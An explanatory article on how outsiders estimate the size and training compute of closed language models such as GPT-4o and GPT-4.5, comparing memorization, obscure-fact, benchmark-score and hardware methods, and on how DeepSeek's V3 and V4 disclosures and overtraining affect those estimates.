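*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from how well it has memorized popular texts, without using prices or hardware. *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the Bible appear many times in the training data of nearly every large model, and a model with more parameters can memorize more of them. Nikolić chose 37 such texts, cut fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from random places in them, and had each model predict the next word. Four recent, obscure works gave a baseline for how well each model predicts words it has not memorized. Testing one model takes about 123,000 queries.

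This yields 444 accuracy figures per model. Nikolić reduced them to one index, z, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average on which the models differ most. Nineteen open models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters then supplied a curve:

parameters (in billions) = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

All 19 are *dense* models, meaning that every token uses every parameter. The curve fits them well, with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. A second method uses a statistical test to check whether one model predicts the 37 texts significantly better than another. When one does, it is the larger model about 90% of the time.

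The method gives only lower bounds because many closed models probably use a mixture-of-experts design, and such models tend to recall text like smaller dense ones. Nikolić therefore halves the curve's estimate, finds the largest dense open model that the closed model beats, and reports whichever number is higher.

In a test on sixteen open mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true parameter count, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that count. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, and its bound was 111 billion. No single correction factor could turn such bounds into sizes. The bounds are also a little less safe than these results suggest. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, the curve gave 302 billion, and the bound was below the true size only because the method halves the curve's estimate.

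For GPT-4o, the curve gives 139 billion parameters, or 69 billion after halving. GPT-4o also beat Command A, a dense model from the Canadian company Cohere with 111 billion parameters, so its bound is 111 billion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same bound, so Nikolić infers that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger. The shared bound is weak evidence for this, since 111 billion is just the size of one comparison model. MiMo-V2-Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, also have this bound.

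The largest comparison models are two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, so a direct comparison can't show that any closed model is larger than that. The highest bound among the 21 closed models, 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, comes from the curve.

The bound is too low for a model that refuses to complete literary passages or that lost much of its general knowledge during training for coding. It could be too high for a model that reasons before answering, so Nikolić left out models whose reasoning users can't switch off, including OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro. The bound would also be too high if a lab had repeated the classics in its training data more often than open developers do.

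A bound on a model's size doesn't bound its training compute, however, because it covers total parameters and the formula uses only active ones. If all of GPT-4o's parameters are active, 111 billion parameters and Llama 3.1's token count give about 10²⁵ FLOP. But a mixture-of-experts GPT-4o could have far more than 111 billion parameters and still have taken less compute to train.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses obscure facts instead of famous texts and gives point estimates of parameter count. A model has to store a fact such as the year a minor museum opened in its parameters, because it can't work it out as it can the answer to a mathematics problem. Li asked 93 open models 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and fitted a line relating their scores to their parameter counts. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Among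 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters.

The 90% interval for each estimate extends about a factor of three in either direction, and may still be too narrow for the largest models. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that Li's code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that at least 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

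Li replied with estimates from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". Two rules that fit the open models about equally well, with R² values of 0.91 and 0.88, gave 7.6 trillion and 3.1 trillion. The open models don't show which rule is right for closed ones, partly because the largest of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has only 1.6 trillion parameters. The revised paper gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

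Refusals also distort these estimates. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.5 at 892 billion, a gap Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often. As a rough check, GPT-4's score of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion parameters on Li's revised line, roughly a third of the 1.8 trillion that Erdil and others attribute to it. GPT-4o's score of 65.4% corresponds to about 390 billion, down from 720 billion in the first version.

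### Matching scores to compute

The most widely used estimate of GPT-4o's training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI took the model's published results on tests such as MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and GPQA, and estimated the compute from each using its curves of score against compute. The figure is the median of those estimates.

Epoch AI used the efficiency of open models to estimate GPT-4o's training compute. It included only models that got at least as much performance from their compute as the Llama 3 family, because it judged that GPT-4o was probably more efficient than Llama 3. Including older, less efficient models would have made the estimate too high.

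To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |

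The estimates for the three Chinese models are all too high, and DeepSeek-V2's is the furthest off. Overestimates are expected when a developer uses better methods than those used for the models the curve is fitted to. Training on benchmark-like questions, or on a stronger model's outputs, also makes the estimate too high. The estimate would be too low for a lab with worse methods than the open developers.

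Epoch AI labels the estimate of GPT-4o's training compute "low-precision". In a separate calculation of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI used 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the 10th and 90th percentiles for that compute.

The estimate depends heavily on how much training methods have improved. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 higher than the March 2023 GPT-4 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. If methods had not changed, their slope of 0.168 implies that this gain would take about 18 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 3.9 × 10²⁶. But if better methods had added 0.297 to capability in each of the two years between the models, the average rate, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 1.2 × 10²⁵, less than GPT-4. Epoch AI's curves give an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5.

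For the same reason, Epoch AI declined to apply the curves to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models the curves are based on. It also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, because their scores reflect the extra compute they use while answering as well as their training.

### Counting chips and days

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's best evidence was about the cluster. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Both ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles.

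An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second in the 16-bit number format commonly used for training. At 35% utilization, a figure in line with published training runs, the hardware formula gives:

low: 40,000 × (90 × 86,400 s) × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

high: 100,000 × (165 × 86,400 s) × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The full range is wider than an 80% interval because each end assumes that both guesses are off in the same direction. If the errors in the two guesses are unrelated and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 80% interval is about 1.3 to 4.0 × 10²⁶, not including uncertainty about utilization.

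The run took between 86 million and 396 million GPU-hours. At Epoch AI's rate of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, it would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Epoch AI expects the true cost to be slightly below Grok 4's, which it estimates at about $500 million.

This method relies on open models the least of the four, taking only the utilization from them. Its weakness is that satellite images of a data center can't show what job is running inside. The estimate is too high if OpenAI used part of the cluster for other work, or if the run stopped for long periods to fix faults. It is too low if OpenAI also used other data centers or kept training after September.

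Chip counts can also rule out large training runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You on why GPT-5 was not a 10²⁷ FLOP run. The analyst estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that such a run would take at least 200,000. At 35% utilization, 200,000 H100s would need about 167 days. OpenAI also needed chips for users and experiments, so Josh You thought tying up that many would have been "pretty irresponsible".

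Based on the hardware available in late 2023 and very early 2024, Nesov estimates that GPT-4o's pre-training used about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost five times Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores. A lab need not use all the chips it could get, so this method is better for setting an upper limit than for estimating the actual compute.

### When the estimates disagree

The table compares the estimates for GPT-4o. The compute figures in the first three rows assume a dense model and Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion training tokens.

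| Evidence | Source | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized text | Nikolić | At least 111 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Price and speed | Erdil | About 200 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Obscure facts | Li (revised line) | About 390 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Benchmark scores | Epoch AI | – | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Available hardware | Nesov | – | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

The third and fourth rows are probably close by luck, since both methods are often off by a factor of two or three. The first four rows are also not independent. Three of them use Llama 3.1 405B's token count, and the model also supplies Nikolić's largest comparison models and one of the points on Epoch AI's curves. If Llama 3.1 was an unusual model, all four rows could be wrong in the same direction.

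Nesov suggests that overtraining could explain the gap between scores and hardware. If OpenAI overtrained GPT-4o to make it cheap to run, the model took more compute than one would estimate from its scores. Nesov guesses that GPT-4o may perform like a compute-optimal model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the compute he thinks it took. That is plausible, but Epoch AI's curves already include the Llama 3 models, which Meta also overtrained, so overtraining can explain the whole gap only if OpenAI overtrained much more than Meta did.

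For its database, Epoch AI prefers the methods that involve the least guessing. It first tries to count operations from the model's size and training data. If it can't, it estimates from the training hardware, and if that information is also missing, it uses benchmark scores. When it has several weak clues, it combines them. For example, it averaged estimates based on benchmark scores and hardware to get 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

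For Claude Opus 4, it started from a smaller relative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It reasoned that the larger model must have taken more, and estimated 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. It gives no number for o1, GPT-4.1 and several others, but judges that they probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. It lists another 22 models that it believes fall below that threshold, though it can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

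Averaging helps less when one estimate is clearly based on better information. For GPT-4.5, the compute range estimated from the cluster is 1.7 to 7.7 times the estimate from benchmark scores, and Epoch AI used the cluster to estimate the cost. The gap could mean that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than the open models on the curve. Much of it could also be error in the score-based estimate, which can be off by a factor of five.

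Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from its benchmark scores, so using that estimate to study how scores depend on compute would be circular. Epoch AI therefore tells users of its database to exclude such estimates from these studies.

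## What did DeepSeek disclose, and how did it change estimates of closed labs?

Most of the GPT-4o estimates above rely on one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On December 26, 2024, five months after that model's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with about an eleventh of the training compute. DeepSeek also reported how much chip time the training took. Either training had suddenly become much more efficient, or Llama had been a poor guide to how efficiently the best labs could train models.

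### What people expected in 2024

Llama 3.1 405B was the best public guide to the cost of a frontier model. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train it, which would cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy as writing that this level of capability was "supposed to require" clusters of about 16,000 GPUs and that labs were already setting up clusters of around 100,000. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, recalls in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that early in 2024 many people would have expected the next class of models to cost more than DeepSeek could afford.

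Published estimates of progress were also modest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error fell 2.8× a year. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate of progress, a model matching it five months later would have needed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴.

### What DeepSeek reported

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, describes the H800 as a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The H800 has the same computing power but a slower network between chips.

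| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so it didn't actually pay anyone $5.576 million. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the range Denain and Wu used for two other Chinese companies, the same hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each, a typical market price for an H100, would cost about $61 million.

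DeepSeek stated that the total covers only V3's official training and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Lambert adds that it leaves out other projects that went into V3, such as the reasoning model that generated some of its training data.

The formula from the first section gives the pre-training compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

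Dividing the total operations by the pre-training GPU-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or about 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is normal for a large run. Outsiders can't verify the number of tokens DeepSeek reported, but it is consistent with the GPU-hours.

### Eleven times less than Llama

Meta reports its model's token count and compute in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The last two rows of this table come from DeepSeek's own tests of both models before fine-tuning.

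| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam | 64.4% | 52.8% |
| Error in predicting a mixed collection of text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |

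Meta also got about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second out of each chip, so DeepSeek saved chip time by doing less arithmetic. Nearly all of that reduction came from having 10.9 times fewer active parameters, since the number of tokens hardly differed.

V3 was well ahead of Llama in mathematics, coding and Chinese, but Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text and clearly better on a reading-comprehension test. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains part of V3's lead. On a cautious reading, V3 roughly matched Llama's general command of language with an eleventh of the compute.

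### Where the savings came from

Most of V3's layers contain 257 experts. One processes every token, and a router picks 8 of the other 256, so each token uses 5.5% of the model's parameters. DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with a dense model of equal quality, so its report doesn't show exactly how much compute this saved.

Mixture-of-experts models tend to send too many tokens to a few popular experts, so the chips that run the other experts sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalize imbalance during training, but the penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustable bonus, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused.

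Spreading the experts over many chips also creates network traffic. DeepSeek reported that the chips needed about as much time to exchange data as to do arithmetic, so its engineers wrote software that does both at once.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. With so few bits, one unusually large value can ruin the precision of the others, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. The real gain is less than 2×, according to Interconnects, because some steps still need more precision. Patel and colleagues write that leading US labs had trained in 8-bit for some time, so this part of V3's efficiency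 was probably not new to them.

*Multi-token prediction* trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one, so it learns more from the same text. V3 needs one extra layer for this beyond its 61, which adds about 2% to the training compute. DeepSeek can drop the extra layer after training, or use it to predict tokens ahead during text generation. These predictions are right 85–90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

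DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction and the new balancing method on models with about 21 billion active parameters, holding the training data fixed.

| Test | Without → with multi-token prediction | Old → new balancing method |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting text (bits per byte) | 0.658 → 0.657 | 0.656 → 0.652 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.5% → 66.6% | 68.3% → 67.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3% → 74.0% | 70.7% → 74.5% |
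| HumanEval (programming) | 44.5% → 53.7% | 40.2% → 46.3% |

Both changes helped with mathematics and programming, slightly lowered the general-knowledge score and barely affected text prediction. An analyst using prediction error, the measure behind the 2024 estimate of 2.8× a year, would hardly have noticed them.

*Latent attention*, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in May 2024, mainly makes the model cheaper to run. As a Transformer generates text, it stores a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, which grows with the conversation. V3 compresses this record and expands it when needed. Given the sizes DeepSeek reports, an ordinary design would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while V3 stores 576, or 98% fewer. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93.3%, and Huawei's *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025)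 puts it at up to 93.3%, presumably because both compare latent attention with a design that already stores less.

Of these techniques, only the sparse experts lower the FLOP count much. The 8-bit arithmetic and the networking software reduce the chip time for each operation, and multi-token prediction gets more capability out of the same compute. Comparing models only by FLOP would therefore miss the savings in chip time. Most of the value of latent attention comes outside training, so a comparison of training costs alone would miss it.

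### V3 was far ahead of the trend set by Llama

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× to 4× a year, it should fall by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 in five months, the time between the releases of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. V3 used 11.5 times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, which is a rate of about 350× a year. Even at MIRI's high estimate of 60× a year, the factor would be only 5.5.

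The simplest explanation is that Llama's methods were already behind when Meta released it. DeepSeek-V2 had come out two months earlier with sparse experts and latent attention, while Llama 3.1 405B was a dense model. On a trend of 4× a year, the remaining factor of about 6.5 equals 16 months of progress. Some of the gap could exist because Meta settled on its methods long before the release. But even if Meta did so a full year before DeepSeek, the trend would explain only a factor of 4 of the full gap, leaving nearly a factor of 3.

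Meta may have had good reasons to choose a dense model, which is simpler to train. DeepSeek later saw sudden jumps in error while training V4 and traced them to the mixture-of-experts layers. But a cautious choice makes Llama a poor benchmark for what a closed lab could achieve. An analyst who assumes that OpenAI was only as efficient as Meta could overestimate GPT-4o's training compute several times over. In the previous section's test, Epoch AI's score-based method similarly overestimated V2's compute by a factor of 4.6.

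### Amodei's case that V3 was on trend

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, then compared V3 with one of his own company's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and argued that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve. His argument has four steps:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Anthropic trained it 9 to 12 months before he wrote.
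- The cost of a given capability falls about 4× a year, so by the end of 2024 an equally good model should have been 3 to 4 times cheaper.
- V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount equal to about a factor of 2 in training cost.
- It would therefore be normal for V3 to cost up to 4 × 2 = 8 times less than Sonnet.

Amodei's trend predicts that V3 would cost about one-eighth as much as Sonnet. Since V3 cost $5.6 million, it matches the trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, but if it was lower than that, V3 saved less than the trend predicts. This is why he called DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

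The second step is a little generous, because Amodei described the comparable US models as 7 to 10 months older than V3. At 4× a year, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, so the expected saving is 4.5× to 6.3×, including the factor of 2 for quality. The table compares V3 with both versions of the trend for three possible costs of Sonnet.

| If Sonnet cost | V3 was cheaper by | Compared with Amodei's 8× | Compared with 4.5–6.3× |
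|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6× | Behind | Behind |
| $30 million | 5.4× | Behind | On trend |
| $50 million | 9.0× | Slightly ahead | Ahead |

The figure "a few $10M's" is too vague to show whether V3 was slightly ahead of or behind the trend, but it does rule out V3 being 50 or 100 times cheaper than comparable closed models.

The adjustment for quality matters more. Without it, V3 would be on trend only if Sonnet had cost $12 million to $18 million, which is hard to reconcile with "a few $10M's". In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored below the October 2024 version of Sonnet on real software problems (42.0% against 50.8%) and graduate-level science (59.1% against 65.0%), but far above it in a mathematics competition (39.2% against 16.0%). On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, doubling compute adds about 0.12, which is what the best models gain in two and a half months. Benchmarks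 can't reliably measure such a small difference between two models with such different strengths.

Amodei also had reasons to present V3 as ordinary. He wrote that his main goal was to defend US controls on chip exports to China, and his company competes with DeepSeek. A low figure for Sonnet makes V3 look less impressive, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it. It is unclear whether the figure uses rental prices, as DeepSeek's does. The rate of 4× a year was Amodei's guess.

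If Anthropic spent $20 million to $50 million training Sonnet, it spent less than the $62 million that Llama 3.1 405B would have cost at $2 per GPU-hour, and got a model that scores higher on most tests. Llama's training was therefore less efficient, unless Amodei understated Sonnet's cost or Anthropic's chip time was unusually cheap.

### What changed in the estimates of closed labs

V3 gave analysts a second reference model, and it leads to much lower compute estimates than Llama does. V3 does about as well as GPT-4o on most of DeepSeek's tests, though worse on a test of factual recall. GPT-4o came out seven months earlier. If training efficiency improves 4× a year, the methods of that time would have needed 2.2 times as much compute as V3 used. GPT-4o would then have taken about 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores and much closer to the 4.7 ×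 10²⁴ that the price method gave for a sparse GPT-4o.

That calculation assumes OpenAI was as efficient as DeepSeek. OpenAI could have used much more compute, for example if it overtrained GPT-4o. The calculation could also be too low if DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as Patel and colleagues suspect.

Sonnet's reported cost can also be converted into compute. At $2 per GPU-hour and the 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second that both Meta and DeepSeek got from each chip, $20 million to $50 million buys 1.2 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be 4 to 9 times the compute used for V3. Epoch AI's range for Sonnet is similar, at 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this is weak confirmation if Epoch AI started from Amodei's statement.

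Published compute estimates for individual closed models changed less than the public debate did. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, for instance, is still 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The most notable revisions were to the estimated yearly rate of progress. In 2020, a team led by Amodei estimated the gain from better algorithms at 1.68× a year. In his essay he raised this to about 4×, noting that the older figure left out hardware and some other efficiency gains. Ho's estimates rose from 2.8× in 2024 to 6× in 2025 and a best guess of 10× in 2026. These figures cover different kinds of progress and are based on many models, so V3 can explain only part of the increase.

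### What the $5.6 million left out

In *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader asked how investors could expect Nvidia to earn so much if frontier models cost only $10 million to $100 million each. Much of the answer is that labs use most of their chips for other things.

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. These included about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with many more H20s, a weaker model, on order. Patel's group estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of that fleet. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them to serve users and run other experiments, so V3 accounts for only part of the $1.6 billion.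 These are outside estimates. Amodei repeated the 50,000 figure but cautioned that it might not be true.

Lambert guessed that V3's pre-training experiments took 2 to 4 times as much compute as the reported run, which would add $11 million to $22 million to the cost. When his own team fine-tuned a model called Tülu 3, it trained about 1,000 versions and released very few. He put the cost of running all of DeepSeek at closer to $500 million a year, including staff. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors.

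Lambert guesses that the final run was 20–33% of the compute for V3's pre-training research. Denain and Wu estimate only a tenth for OpenAI in 2024, but their figure covers all of OpenAI's research, including projects that never led to a release.

Newer figures come from press reports. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (Huang, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites The Information's report that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026, at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The spending includes renting servers and buying chips.

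The 2025 figure is well below Lambert's $500 million, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because infrastructure spending excludes salaries and the chips High-Flyer bought in earlier years. By either measure, V3's $5.6 million was at most a few percent of a year's spending.

Huang also puts DeepSeek's revenue for the same seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan and its net loss at about 715 million. The loss is much smaller than the 11 billion yuan of infrastructure spending, presumably because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years in their accounts. Inferring DeepSeek's compute from its losses would therefore give far too low an estimate.

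DeepSeek may soon have to publish audited accounts. It has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reported in July that the company planned to finish its financial reports by the end of December 2026, file soon after and start trading in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported in October that it had raised another $15 billion privately. Audited accounts would replace leaked figures for total spending, but they may not separate spending on training from spending on serving users.

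### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes in April 2026. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no equivalent of V3's table of GPU-hours and dollars, but DeepSeek still reports parameters and tokens, so the formula can be applied. The release dates and compute for the models in the series are as follows.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
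|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | About 8 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro's pre-training took about a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B's, and DeepSeek places the model 3 to 6 months behind the best closed ones. The formula leaves out some of the compute actually used. V3's pre-training never restarted from an earlier point, but V4's had repeated jumps in error, which DeepSeek at first handled by going back to an earlier version of the model. The formula also doesn't count the compute DeepSeek used to train separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and merge them into the final one.

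V4-Flash is the better test of how fast efficiency improved, because it used slightly less pre-training compute than V3. Before fine-tuning, it beat V3.2, a later model of V3's size, on 17 of DeepSeek's 24 benchmarks, mostly by a few points. It did worse on one mathematics test and one programming test. If efficiency improved 4× a year, matching V3 after 16 months should have taken about 6 times less compute, but V4-Flash used only 1.3 times less.

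On the graduate-level science test, the finished V3 model scored 59.1%. The finished V4-Flash scores 71.2% when it answers immediately and 88.1% when it reasons for as long as it can. Much of that gain came from extra computing at the time of use and from reinforcement learning after pre-training, and DeepSeek doesn't report how much compute the reinforcement learning used. An analyst who divides the finished model's scores by its pre-training compute would credit the whole gain to more efficient training.

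DeepSeek also overtrained V4-Flash much more than V3, using about 2,500 training tokens per active parameter compared with 400 for V3. The same methods might therefore have reached V4-Flash's scores with less training compute.

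## How does training small models for cheap use distort the estimates?

When a developer overtrains a model, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash, the model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. An analyst who knows only the size has to assume how many tokens the model was trained on, and open developers' choices of tokens per parameter vary by a factor of more than 200.

### The split that gives the lowest error

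Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for prediction error:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can go below. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Training compute is 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a developer can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at about the same rate as the budget grows. The best split was about 20 tokens per parameter, such as 205 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters.

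Under the older Kaplan guidance, a lab with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

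### Why developers train past the optimum

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. A developer also pays to run the model. Each token costs about 6 operations per parameter in training and 2 in use, so the compute over the model's lifetime is:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × tokens processed for users

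Running a model has taken as much compute as training it once users have sent and received three times as many tokens as it was trained on. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) looked for the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D that minimize the total compute for training and running a model at a given prediction error.

According to Sardana and colleagues, a developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens, should train a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much data. This raises the training compute by 29% but cuts the compute for running the model by 55%, so the total falls by 28%.

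The savings come sooner when measured in dollars, because a chip that generates text one token at a time may achieve only 1% of its peak speed, compared with about 50% in training. For a model of the same quality that answers 1.5 billion requests, the cheapest choice was 16 billion parameters trained on 3.35 trillion tokens, about 210 tokens per parameter, which would save the developer 17% of the lifetime cost.

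Training a small model on extra data to make it cheap to use only works if the model keeps improving. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, and the prediction error kept falling throughout training. Only the smallest model was trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others got 1,000 or less. Very long training also helped less than Hoffmann's formula predicts, which makes sense because most of the runs behind the formula used no more than about 100 tokens per parameter.

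Newer ways of using models strengthen the case for overtraining. One is to have a model attempt each question several times and count it as a success if any attempt is correct. On a fixed budget for answering, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, took this into account and found that the best models were much smaller and trained for much longer than Hoffmann's rule recommends. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is a guess.

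### Later studies and sparse models

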